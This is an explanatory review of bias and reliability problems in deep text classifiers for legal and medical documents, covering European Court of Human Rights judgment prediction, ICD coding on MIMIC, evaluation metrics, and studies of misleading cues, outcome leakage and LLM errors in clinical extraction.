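# Bias and reliability problems in deep text classifiers for legal and medical documents, and how explanations expose them

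## What legal and clinical text classifiers do and how their errors are counted

A text classifier is a program that assigns a document one or more labels from a fixed list. A spam filter is a familiar example. Law firms, hospitals and researchers also use classifiers on company emails in lawsuits, court files, and the summaries doctors write when patients go home, where mistakes are more serious. A deep classifier is a neural network with many layers that learns the link between text and label from thousands of documents people have already labelled. It has no written rules that people can simply look up afterwards. It may rely on evidence that a lawyer or doctor would accept, or on some accident in how the documents were written, and its test score can be much the same either way.

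### The jobs

In American litigation each side can demand documents from the other. A document within the scope of the demand is "responsive", and document review separates responsive documents from the rest. *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues, 2019), which comes from a law firm and a consultancy with its own review software, reports that companies routinely spend millions of dollars on document review. Lawyers call software that does this sorting predictive coding or technology-assisted review. A single responsive passage makes the whole document responsive, which matters for explanations because the label of a spreadsheet thousands of pages long can depend on a few lines.

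Legal judgment prediction means predicting a court's decision from a text describing the case. *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) defines three versions of the task for human rights cases: predicting whether the state violated any right, which rights it violated, and how important the case is on a four-point scale.

ICD coding assigns codes from the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases to a patient's record. Hospitals use these codes for billing, and epidemiologists use them to count diseases. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* that the American version, ICD-10-CM, has over 70,000 codes, from which a coder or a program must pick the few that fit a discharge summary thousands of words long. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2022) note in *A Unified Review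 of Deep Learning for Automated Medical Coding* that common illnesses dominate the training data, while most codes rarely appear in it.

Risk prediction estimates the probability of a future event, such as death in hospital or readmission within a month. Some systems use only the clinical notes, while *Integrating Text and Time-Series into (Large) Language Models to Predict Medical Outcomes* (2025) combines notes with measurements taken over time. Fact extraction turns information already in the notes into database entries. For example, doctors tend to record whether a patient smokes, drinks or uses drugs in a sentence of free text, which a classifier converts to an entry such as "current use" or "past use". *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* (2025) compares several kinds of network on extraction from patient records.

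### Where the documents come from

Much of the research uses two public collections. The first comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Its online database, HUDOC, holds judgments, decisions, advisory opinions and reports, according to *Combining topic modelling and citation network analysis to study case law* (2024). In a judgment, the Court rules on whether the state violated a right, while in a decision it often rules only on whether it will consider the complaint.

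Researchers use the section of the text that sets out the facts as the input and the outcome as the label. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* that court staff draft this section while the case is running and do not finalise it until the Court has decided. The task is therefore not strictly prediction.

*LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021), a collection of legal benchmarks, divides about 11,000 of these cases by date: 9,000 from 2001 to 2016 for training, 1,000 for tuning, and 1,000 from 2017 to 2019 for testing. In its Task A, the label is the set of Convention articles, out of ten, that the Court found violated; in Task B, it is the set that the applicant alleged were violated. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, collected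 about 390,000 records from HUDOC, dated up to December 2025. About 89,000 were in English with usable metadata, and filtering left 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. A program that always answered "violation" would be right on 91% of these cases, one reason they reduced the violation cases to 1,573 before running experiments.

The medical collection is MIMIC, which holds records from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its third edition, MIMIC-III, appeared in 2015 and covers over 40,000 patients. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the successor, which covers adults admitted to the emergency department or intensive care between 2008 and 2019. MIMIC-IV contains laboratory results, prescriptions, bedside measurements, dates of death, and the ICD codes that trained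 staff assigned for billing after reviewing the signed notes. The database has grown since then, and *M3*, a paper on querying it in conversation, reports about 364,627 people and 546,028 hospital stays as of version 3.0.

Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023) released the free text separately as *MIMIC-IV-Note*, which contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and 2,321,355 radiology reports. Their software replaced each name or other identifying detail it found with three underscores, so anyone testing whether a patient's name affects a model's output has to put names back in. Access requires a short training course and a signed agreement.

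### From document to label

Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras discuss a Strasbourg case in which police officers beat a man for several hours. Suppose that its statement of facts is 2,588 words long, the average in their test set.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A rarer word such as "concussion" may become two or three tokens, so the case comes to rather more than 2,588 of them. The tokens go into an encoder, a network such as BERT that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers). The encoder has already picked up general patterns of language through practice at filling in masked words; LEGAL-BERT, a variant, practised on legislation, court cases and contracts. Developers add a small final layer and train the whole on labelled cases, a step that they call fine-tuning. The final layer multiplies the document's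 vector *h* by a vector of weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

A task with many labels needs one such score for each label.

Documents can be too long for BERT, which accepts at most 512 tokens. A crude remedy is to keep the beginning of the document and drop the rest. When Chalkidis and colleagues tried this, the model's macro-F1 (a score out of 100, defined below) was 17.0, lower than the 39.7 from a rule that always gives the more common answer. They then had BERT encode each paragraph of the facts separately and added a second layer that uses learned weights to combine the paragraph vectors into one vector for the case. This hierarchical BERT scored 82.0, the best result in the study.

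PLM-ICD, an encoder-based system for ICD coding, takes a similar approach. It encodes the note in chunks of 128 tokens, then weighs the chunks' contents separately for each code, as *Code Like Humans* (2025) explains. Other designers changed the encoder itself so that each token exchanges information with only some of the others, which lets Longformer and BigBird accept 4,096 tokens. However, a longer window does not guarantee a better classifier. When Namazov and colleagues compared the options on their new Strasbourg data, LEGAL-BERT on 512-token chunks did better than both a legal Longformer and ModernBERT, a newer encoder.

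A score becomes a label only when somebody picks a threshold. If the police case scores 0.71, it is labeled "violation" at a threshold of 0.5 and "no violation" at 0.8. Wang and colleagues tuned one threshold per encoder on notes held back from training. A litigation team has to weigh how many responsive documents it would miss against how many irrelevant ones it would have to read.

### Counting errors

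Take a lawsuit with 100,000 documents, of which 5,000 are responsive. The model flags 8,000, and 4,000 of those flags are right.

| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 91,000 | 92,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of responsive documents that the model finds, here 4,000 of 5,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are responsive, here 4,000 of 8,000, or 50%. Accuracy is the share of all documents that the model labels correctly, here 4,000 plus 91,000 out of 100,000, or 95%. A model that flags nothing also has 95% accuracy, because it labels all 95,000 non-responsive documents correctly, even though it finds none of the responsive ones.

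Accuracy can also mislead in medicine when an outcome is rare. In the version of MIMIC-IV that Johnson and colleagues describe, 2.1% of hospital admissions ended in death, so a program that predicts survival for every admission is 97.9% accurate without identifying any of the deaths.

F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high. In the example it is 0.62. When there are many labels, micro-F1 is the score calculated from the total hits, false alarms and misses across all labels. Macro-F1 is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for each label.

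A system's micro-F1 alone doesn't show how badly it does on uncommon diagnoses. For example, if a common code has 900 hits, 100 false alarms and 100 misses (F1 0.90), and a rare one has 1 hit, 9 false alarms and 9 misses (F1 0.10), the micro-F1 is 0.89 and the macro-F1 is 0.50. The relative gap can be larger in practice. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the full MIMIC-IV code list, PLM-ICD had a micro-F1 of 59.6% and a macro-F1 of 23.7%.

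All of these depend on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen responsive document gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-responsive one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers favour AUROC for risk prediction, where the hospital may choose the threshold.

AUROC does not account for how rare the target is. The model above wrongly flags 4.2% of non-responsive documents. If that rate and the 80% recall stay the same but only 500 of the 100,000 documents are responsive, precision falls from 50% to about 9%, while AUROC can remain unchanged. AUROC also does not measure calibration, which is whether events given a probability of, say, 80% happen 80% of the time.

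### The same jobs with a prompt

A large language model needs no final classification layer and, in principle, no labelled examples. The user writes an instruction, attaches the document, and asks for the label in a fixed format that a program can extract. Long documents are less of an obstacle because a model such as Llama 3.1 accepts up to 128,000 tokens. Developers now offer or test prompted models for most of the work above, including the choice of applicable human rights articles, for which *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) compares one with a trained classifier. In the simplest set-up, the model writes only a label, so the user has no score and cannot adjust a decision threshold.

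Recent evidence from document review is disputed. The law firm Redgrave reported in 2026 that a generative tool, Relativity's aiR, found 87.7% of responsive documents at 28.6% precision, while an older trained classifier from the same vendor found 64.4% at 39.2% precision. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and objected that the older tool's figures counted only documents that junior lawyers had also approved. With that filter applied to both tools, recall is 59.5% for aiR and 64% for the older tool; without it, recall is 88% and 97.2%. The 97.2% figure makes the older tool look better than it is, because the tool had by then put forward 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. Cormack and Grossman have an interest in the result, since they devised a rival method that does well in their paper, but their correction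 to the headline comparison looks right. All these recall figures are based on just 73 responsive documents in an expert's sample of 1,000.

Fine-tuned encoders keep their clearest advantage in ICD coding over the full code list. On full MIMIC-III, Wang and colleagues got a micro-F1 of at most 5.7% by prompting a language model, against 59.7% for PLM-ICD. Further training on coded notes raised the same language model's score to 56.6%, and on the 50 most common codes it beat the encoder. They tested only small models, of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, so the prompting result is weak evidence of how the largest systems would perform.

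de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, had far better luck with prompts: 28 of 33 models passed an F1 of 0.8. But they gave the models short clinical phrases and a list of candidate codes from a search engine, which is a much easier task than coding a whole discharge summary. Some pipelines now split the work, with an encoder drawing up a shortlist and a language model checking it. *Generalistic or Specific Embeddings, Which is Better?* (2026) cites a review in which this arrangement greatly improved precision and kept recall between 0.6 and 0.7.

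Encoders also remain in use for narrower clinical classification tasks. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) recommends fine-tuning over prompting for that task, based on a comparison of encoders with about 340 million parameters and prompted models with up to 70 billion. Research on explanations still relies on encoders too, partly because they give a numerical score for every label and anyone with the weights can trace how that score changes with the text.

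### Terms for a wrong reason

Precision and recall count wrong labels, but they do not show when a correct label rests on a bad reason. Researchers have a separate set of terms for that problem, which they do not use very consistently.

A *misleading cue*, also called a "shortcut" or "spurious correlation", is a feature of the text that predicts the label in the training data but has no legal or clinical bearing on it. Santosh and colleagues note that applicants allege certain violations more often against a few governments. The country's name therefore helps to predict the outcome, although no judge should base a decision on it. A *confounder* is something that influences both the text and the outcome. For example, the Court dismisses applications that arrive too late, and their statements of facts tend to be short because the Court needs few facts to dismiss them. Lateness therefore creates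 a link between short texts and lost cases.

An *attribution* is a number that represents how much a word or passage contributed to a prediction. Software usually shows attributions as highlights. In the police case, one of Chalkidis and colleagues' networks gave high weights to "concussion" and "bruises", and also to "Kharkiv", a city. How far to trust such weights depends on how the software computes them. A *rationale* is the set of passages that a human expert marks as the reason for a label. For *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (2021), a legal expert read the facts of 50 cases and selected the paragraphs that clearly indicated an alleged violation. Many authors, including Namazov and colleagues, also use "rationale" for passages that a program selects.

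*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation identifies what drove the model's output. If a highlight covers the paragraphs about the beating, and the score stays at 0.71 after someone deletes them, there is good reason to doubt that the highlight is faithful. *Plausibility* is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a human reader. A cardiologist will find a highlight on "chest pain" plausible even if the model predicted a heart attack because of the name of the ward. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. Namazov and colleagues found that passages which scored well on faithfulness differed substantially from the reasons that legal experts gave.

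A *counterfactual edit* changes one thing in a document to test whether the prediction changes. For example, a researcher might change "he" to "she" throughout a discharge summary and compare the two risk scores. *Over-reliance* is an error by the user, such as a medical coder accepting the software's suggested code for pneumonia although the note reads "pneumonia ruled out".

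## Misleading cues in court judgments

Santosh and colleagues found that a network could score above 80 on Strasbourg cases while depending heavily on the numbers printed beside the paragraphs. Their network resembled the hierarchical BERT that had scored 82.0, and they trained it on the same 2019 collection of cases. Oana Ichim, a co-author and expert on the Court, helped them look for features of the text that separated the two outcomes but would mean nothing to a human rights lawyer.

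### How the corpus planted the cues

The Court dismisses some complaints as inadmissible, for instance because the applicant did not first go to the domestic courts, without deciding whether the state committed a violation. The collection has two labels, "violation" and "non-violation", and puts these complaints under "non-violation". They account for 2,608 of its 7,100 training cases and nearly three-quarters of the non-violation class.

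The Court lays out judgments on admissible cases and inadmissibility decisions differently. A judgment has a Procedure section before the Facts that gives the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. An inadmissibility decision usually gives those details in a stock sentence at the top of the Facts. The collection contains only the Facts, so almost all inadmissible cases open with the stock sentence and the admissible ones lack it. Paragraph numbers continue across sections, so the Facts of a judgment also start at a higher number.

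| Training cases | Violation | Non-violation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 3,551 | 3,549 |
| Inadmissible cases | 0 | 2,608 |
| Average first paragraph number | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Average length in sentences | 55 | 35 |
| Share containing "represented" | 17% | 68% |

These differences are large enough that predicting "non-violation" whenever the word "represented" appears would be correct for about 75% of the training cases.

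To find out whether the network used the paragraph numbers, Santosh and colleagues deleted them from the test cases and changed nothing else. Macro-F1 fell from 81.23 to 51.16, not far above the 39.7 that comes from always giving the more common answer. Yet when they deleted the numbers from the training cases as well and trained again, the score was 82.67, slightly better than before. The numbers were convenient but not necessary, and the retrained network must have relied on something else. That could have been legal substance or another accident of layout. At least some of it was layout, because inserting "represented" into the facts of a violation case flipped the predicted label. (They do not report how often.)

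Santosh and colleagues mistakenly write that "represented" strongly correlates with the positive class, which they label "violation". By their own count, the word appears in 68% of non-violation cases and 17% of violation cases. Their explanation of the stock sentence also associates the word with non-violation, and the insertion test makes sense only if that association is correct. The error is in the wording and does not affect their results.

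### Finding the words

Sentence counts and paragraph numbers are easy to check once someone thinks of it, but suspicious words are harder to find among the many thousands in the corpus. Having a lawyer review every word would be slow, so Santosh and colleagues used a very simple model to draw up a shortlist.

The simple model is a decision tree, which sorts cases by yes-or-no questions such as "does the text contain 'lawyer'?" The researchers limited each tree to a depth of three, or at most three questions per case. After training one tree, they noted the words it used, removed those words from the data, and trained another. Repeating this reveals the strongest predictors a few at a time. On the violation task, trees that used single words performed almost as well as the BERT models before the researchers removed any words, and their performance dropped steeply after the fifth round.

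Some words get into a tree by luck, because they occur in a handful of cases that happen to share an outcome. To filter these out, the researchers calculated the local mutual information (LMI) of each word *w* and label *y*:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here p(y) is the share of all cases that have the label, and p(y | w) is the share among cases containing the word. The logarithm is positive if the word makes the label more likely, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes the label less likely. The factor p(w, y), the share of all cases that have both the word and the label, gives more weight to common words. Santosh and colleagues write the ratio p(y | w) / p(y) as p(w | y) / p(w), which is equal by Bayes' rule.

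Based on the counts in the table, about 2,413 non-violation cases and 604 violation cases contain "represented", so 80% of the cases with the word are non-violations, compared with 50% of all cases. With natural logarithms, the word's LMI for non-violation is (2,413 / 7,100) × log(0.80 / 0.50), or about 0.16. A word that appears in only ten cases, all of them non-violations, predicts the label perfectly in the training data, but its LMI is (10 / 7,100) × log(1 / 0.50), or about 0.001.

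The method came from research on fact-checking. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) used it in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* on a collection of claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. "Only ever" was a slightly more reliable sign of a refuted claim than "did not" (86% against 83%), but "did not" had nearly three times the LMI because it was much more common.

Ichim then sorted the shortlist into words with legal meaning and words without. For the violation task she rejected eight words: "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph". Most of these fit the stock sentence about the applicant's nationality and lawyer.

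Her test was whether the word could figure in legal reasoning on its own. She rejected "religious" because it does not by itself indicate the content of a rule, whereas "freedom" does. This test is debatable for some of the tasks, because a single word can be useful evidence without being a legal argument. When the task was to predict which articles an applicant had invoked, the rejected words included "detained" and "investigation". Article 5 of the Convention protects people against unlawful detention, and a lawyer guessing which articles were at issue would surely consider the word "detained".

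### Training a network to ignore a cue

The respondent state is harder to remove automatically than paragraph numbers, because even without the country's name, the text still contains its cities, courts and surnames. Santosh and colleagues therefore used adversarial training, which changes how the model is trained, and left the documents unchanged.

Alongside the classifier that predicts the outcome from the encoder's vector, they added a discriminator, a small network that predicts the unwanted cue from the same vector. The discriminator learns to predict the cue as well as it can, while the encoder learns to produce vectors that help the classifier and hinder the discriminator. In symbols, the encoder's training minimises

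L(outcome) − λ × L(cue)

where each *L* is a measure of prediction error and λ sets how strongly to suppress the cue.

Training a network means repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce an error, and the gradient gives the direction and size of each adjustment. A gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the discriminator. It leaves the document's vector unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. Suppose an encoder weight would have to rise by 0.2 to make the country easier to predict. With λ at 0.5, the layer changes that adjustment to −0.1, which is added to any adjustment from the outcome classifier. Over many such steps, the vector loses information about the country unless that information greatly helps the classifier.

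Santosh and colleagues built separate discriminators for the respondent state, the length of the text and the rejected words, and tried them individually and then together. A more recent paper, *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction* (Liang, Ma and Zhu, 2026), tries to steer the network towards the law instead of away from known distractions. It uses a language model to help extract the legal elements of a case and work out which of them cause which outcomes. The resulting causal graph limits how much weight the predictor can give to each part of the text.

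### Comparing the networks with a lawyer's reading

A network can ignore stock phrases and still rely on the wrong paragraphs. To check for this, Santosh and colleagues needed a lawyer's choice of paragraphs, so Ichim marked those she thought pointed to a violation in 25 validation cases and 25 test cases from the 2019 collection.

For three other tasks, Santosh and colleagues used the 50 cases that a different lawyer marked for *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*. In that dataset, a paragraph that gives the applicant's year of birth and country of residence supports no allegation. A paragraph in which he complains that police officers beat him after his arrest supports an allegation under Article 3, which prohibits torture. The dataset also has "silver" rationales for all 11,000 cases. Software collected these by searching the Court's reasoning for references such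 as "see paragraphs 2 and 4". They take little effort to collect, but they cover about 31% of the paragraphs in the test cases, and a judge may cite a paragraph for reasons other than its importance. Santosh and colleagues used only the lawyer's markings, which concern what the applicant alleged, and assumed they would also serve for what the Court found.

They scored each paragraph with integrated gradients, an attribution method, and compared the highest-scoring paragraphs with those the expert had marked. If the expert marked six paragraphs, they took the network's top six, so two paragraphs in common would give an overlap of 33%. The next table gives the average overlap on two tasks, along with macro-F1 for predicting whether there was any violation.

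| Version of the network | Overlap, any violation (%) | Overlap, which articles violated (%) | Macro-F1, any violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of paragraphs | 28.22 | 36.65 | n/a |
| Baseline | 29.73 | 40.10 | 81.23 |
| Paragraph numbers removed | 31.53 | 41.93 | 82.67 |
| Numbers removed, state countered | 33.37 | 43.56 | 81.22 |
| Numbers removed, length countered | 33.58 | 43.12 | 81.99 |
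| Numbers removed, words countered | 33.77 | 44.48 | 82.00 |
| All cues countered | 34.48 | 45.95 | 81.53 |

The baseline's overlap with Ichim's choices was 1.5 points better than chance, with a standard error of more than 3 points. Although the network had a macro-F1 of 81, there was almost no sign that it relied on the paragraphs that an expert considered important. Countering all the cues raised the overlap by nearly 5 points and left macro-F1 about the same, but roughly two-thirds of the top paragraphs were still ones that Ichim had not marked. Santosh and colleagues suspect that the network began relying on other misleading cues that their method missed.

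The sample behind the first column is very small. The paper gives its size as 50 cases per partition in one place and 25 in another, but the described selection of two cases for each of ten articles plus five inadmissible ones adds up to 25. The reported p-value is 0.013 for these test cases and 0.164 for the validation cases. Both p-values compare the version with all cues countered to the one with only the paragraph numbers removed, so neither tests against the baseline.

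The test is also somewhat circular, because Ichim both rejected the words and marked the paragraphs. A network trained to avoid words she dismissed ought to match her choices more closely. She also rated highlights from 40 cases, without being told which network had produced them, and scored the repaired network higher. The results on the other lawyer's rationales are more convincing. Overlap with those rose by 4 to 6 points on all three tasks, which suggests that the effect is real, if small. It is unclear how high the overlap could go, because Santosh and colleagues knew of no study of how far two experts would agree with each other.

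The second column comes from LexGLUE, which leaves out inadmissible cases and so avoids the stock sentence. However, applicants invoke Article 6, the right to a fair trial, in 60% of LexGLUE's training cases, and the Court finds a violation in 85% of those. A network can therefore do well by recognising that a case is about court proceedings, without learning to tell whether they were fair. Santosh and colleagues gave the network the list of alleged articles, so that it only had to predict which had been violated. The baseline then had a macro-F1 of 68.23, which fell to 58.95 when they counted as negatives only the cases in which the applicant had alleged a violation and lost.

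### Facts written after the decision

The Court finalises the facts in these texts only once it knows the outcome, a problem that better formatting would not fix. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) explain in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that the parties usually disagree about what happened, so somebody has to settle the disagreement before the facts are final. Judges also include only the facts that matter under the rules they apply. Ichim gives an example from Strasbourg, where the Court may highlight the failures of a state's authorities when it rules against the state and their efforts when it rules in the state's favour. A classifier trained on such text can appear to predict the judgment by picking up the judge's emphasis, which researchers call outcome leakage.

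Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, separate two tasks that most papers call "prediction". Forecasting a judgment means working from documents that existed before the decision. Classifying a judgment means working from text written afterwards. The Strasbourg court makes it possible to compare them. When it asks a government to respond to a complaint, it publishes a summary of the applicant's account and a list of questions, often years before it rules. The researchers gathered cases that had both this early summary and a final statement of facts, and trained the same types of model on each. These are the macro-F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 540 cases decided in 2019:

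| Model | Final facts | Early summary |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model on words and phrases | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Hierarchical BERT | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| LEGAL-BERT | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The encoders clearly outperformed the linear model on the final facts but not on the early summaries. Results for 2016 to 2018 were similar. But in 2020, hierarchical BERT scored only 0.56 on the final facts and 0.60 on the summaries, and the researchers could not explain why.

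Hindsight probably does not account for the whole gap. The early summary gives only the applicant's side, while the final facts also include the state's, so a forecasting model has less information. Medvedeva and colleagues ruled out length as the explanation, since trimming the final facts to the length of the summaries did not lower the linear model's performance. But they also counted some inadmissible cases as non-violations. If the facts in those decisions began with the stock sentence, some of the 0.92 reflects layout. Their hierarchical BERT took only the first eight paragraphs as input, where that sentence would appear.

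Few researchers work with the harder kind of data. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found that only 12 (7%) used suitable material. Only one of those that trained on text exceeded 70% accuracy, whereas papers that rely on finished judgments have reported 98% and 99%. In *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario*, Nigam, Deroy and colleagues (2024) set out to use only what an Indian judge would have before ruling. However, they used software to extract the factual sentences from finished Supreme Court judgments, which the judges had written with the result in mind. GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 0.70 on the facts alone and 0.74 with statutes, precedents, lower-court rulings and arguments added.

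Highlighting the sentences that influenced a model does not solve this problem. In *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, Medvedeva (2025) criticises models that explain their output using facts taken from the judgment for providing "explanations for non-predictions". A highlight may accurately show which sentence mattered to the model and still be useless to a litigant, because that sentence is not available until the judgment comes out.

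Throwing away all finished judgments would leave most courts with no data. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to find and remove the phrases that revealed the outcome. They used short summaries of 33,158 UK Employment Tribunal claims, written by a language model instructed to leave out the result. Human annotators still found hints of the outcome in 289 of the 1,128 test claims, and models did better on those claims than on the rest.

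Watson and colleagues then had a language model check 5,000 three-word phrases for any that revealed the outcome. It flagged 200, including "sought to amend" and "respondents failed to". A classifier trained on these 200 phrases alone outperformed law PhD students who worked from the same summaries. But when the researchers removed the phrases before training, macro-F1 hardly dropped. They conclude that the texts contain other useful information.

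That conclusion seems too hopeful, because the list of leaks is unreliable. A law professor and a PhD candidate checked 30 phrases and agreed on 73% of them. The language model agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on only 53%, barely better than a coin toss, so some leaks must have stayed in the data. The Strasbourg network also kept its score without the paragraph numbers, but it was still sensitive to the word "represented". A model's score can hold steady after one set of cues is removed either because the model has found legal substance or because it has found other cues.

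### Simple models and large ones

If much of the signal consists of stock words, a complex network may not be worth using. Bhambhoria, Dahan and Zhu (2021), in *Investigating the State-of-the-Art Performance and Explainability of Legal Judgment Prediction*, got the best results then known with Longformer, but attributed its improvement to spurious correlations. XGBoost, an older method that combines many decision trees, performed comparably, and they say it did not have the same problem. That claim may not hold generally, since the trees in the Strasbourg study readily used "represented" and "lawyer". With a simple model, though, a lawyer can see which words it uses and object to them.

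Large language models can also reach a verdict for bad reasons, even without training on a flawed set of court cases. In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two of them built for legal work. Senior lawyers chose ten phrases from each case. The researchers blanked out every possible combination of these phrases, producing 1,024 versions of each case, and recorded how strongly the model favoured the verdict in each version.

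From these scores they calculated the effect of combining phrases. Suppose a model's score for "assault" is 0 with neither "with an axe" nor "bit" in the text, 0.9 with only the first phrase, 0.4 with only the second, and 2.0 with both. The combination then contributes 2.0 − 0.9 − 0.4 + 0 = 0.7 beyond what the phrases contribute separately. The full method also allows for patterns in which any one of several phrases is enough. Legal experts and volunteers marked each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. They usually marked a phrase as forbidden because it described someone else's actions. A combination counted as reliable if it had at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones.

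In one case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, and Bob then kills Charlie with a shovel. SaulLM, a legal model, correctly gave "assault" as the verdict for Andy. But the phrase "with a shovel" raised the score for Andy's assault by 0.93, even though the shovel was Bob's. Only 41.5% of the measured effects were reliable.

The percentage of reliable effects is a poor guide to which verdicts will go wrong. In a robbery case, more than 80% of SaulLM's effects were reliable, yet its answer changed from "robbery" to "not mentioned" when the researchers changed the victim's occupation from judge to volunteer. The changed answer is more worrying than the percentage and easier to interpret. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) reports a similar problem with legal authorities. Models usually name the right authority for a verdict but often keep the same verdict when researchers substitute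 an unrelated authority.

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, made such edits on a much larger scale. They produced 177,100 versions of the facts in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments by changing details such as the level of the court, whether the trial was broadcast online, or whether the defendant had asked for a judge to step aside. They then had sixteen language models propose sentences. Court level is a misleading cue because higher courts tend to hear more serious crimes, so it is associated with long sentences in the records, but it is no reason to punish a particular defendant more. The researchers excluded cases where Chinese law makes the changed detail relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

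The researchers compared each judgment only with altered versions of itself, so differences between crimes could not distort the result. They found systematic shifts across the models, slightly larger for procedural details than for details of the crime and the people involved. Neither a model's size nor its release date made a significant difference. Models whose sentences were closer to those of the real judges were also more biased. This may be because real sentences follow some of the same patterns, so models that learn to match them also learn the bias.

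## Misleading cues in clinical notes

Clinical notes contain misleading cues for some of the same reasons as Strasbourg judgments. Hospital staff use stock phrases, and they often know the outcome a classifier is supposed to predict. Notes also record what doctors suspected and did, which can be medically meaningful but still a poor basis for a classifier's predictions.

### How the cues get in

Report templates are the simplest source of misleading cues. Radiology reports often describe a normal chest X-ray by stating that the examination showed no problems, and an abnormal one by naming the disease. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes a classifier that learned from such reports to associate "chest examination" with the label "no finding". Adding that phrase to every report raised recall for "no finding" by 2.1% and lowered recall for reports with a finding by 2.2%,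 although the phrase gives no information about the patient. The effect was small on average, but the classifier also assigned "no finding" to a test sentence stating that both the examination and the radiograph had found signs of disease.

Copied text can have a similar effect. If doctors on a ward begin each day's note by pasting in the previous one, a patient who stays for two weeks will have a record full of repeated sentences. A classifier could then learn to predict a long stay from the repetition.

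De-identification could also leave a trace. MIMIC-IV-Note, for example, has underscores in place of names. If doctors name the referring hospital and its physicians whenever a patient arrives by transfer, those notes will have more underscores than others. Transferred patients may also be sicker, in which case the underscores would help to predict death. (A later section covers formatting artefacts that researchers found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool for separating a network's internal activity into features.)

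Caregivers' writing habits can mislead a classifier when certain patients tend to see certain staff. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a caregiver who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always writes down the reading, while a colleague rarely does. A classifier could then treat the presence of a reading as a sign of high blood pressure, whatever the number is.

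The author of a note may already know or suspect what a classifier is meant to predict. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) warns that a model meant to diagnose patients may only be finding the diagnosis among the clinicians' first hypotheses. If the admission note contains "likely pneumonia", a classifier can predict pneumonia without using the cough, fever or X-ray.

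### Inferring drug use from drinking

Large language models can apply associations from their training to a clinical note. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, tested whether models report drug use because a patient drinks or smokes. They used social-history sections from MIMIC-III, in which annotators had marked the use of each substance as current, past, or none/unknown. In a typical note, the patient occasionally drinks alcohol and denies using illicit drugs. The model had to copy out any words about drugs, then pick the patient's drug-use status from a list.

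The researchers measured the false positive rate, which is the share of notes without recorded drug use that the model classified as showing current or past use. Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had a rate of 66.21% (96 of 145 notes) when the note documented drinking and 28.83% (64 of 222) when it did not. The pattern was similar for smoking, with a rate of 61.11% when the note documented it and 29.76% when it did not. A false entry could stay in a patient's record for years and affect how doctors treat them.

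Sakib and colleagues then deleted the mentions of alcohol. The rate for drinkers' notes fell by 11 points to 55.17%, which they take as confirmation that the words cause errors. The drop shows that the words have some effect, but it is much smaller than the original 37-point gap between drinkers' notes and the others. Deletion also lowered the rate for the other notes to 25.23%, presumably because many of them contain a phrase such as "denies alcohol". The gap therefore narrowed only to 30 points.

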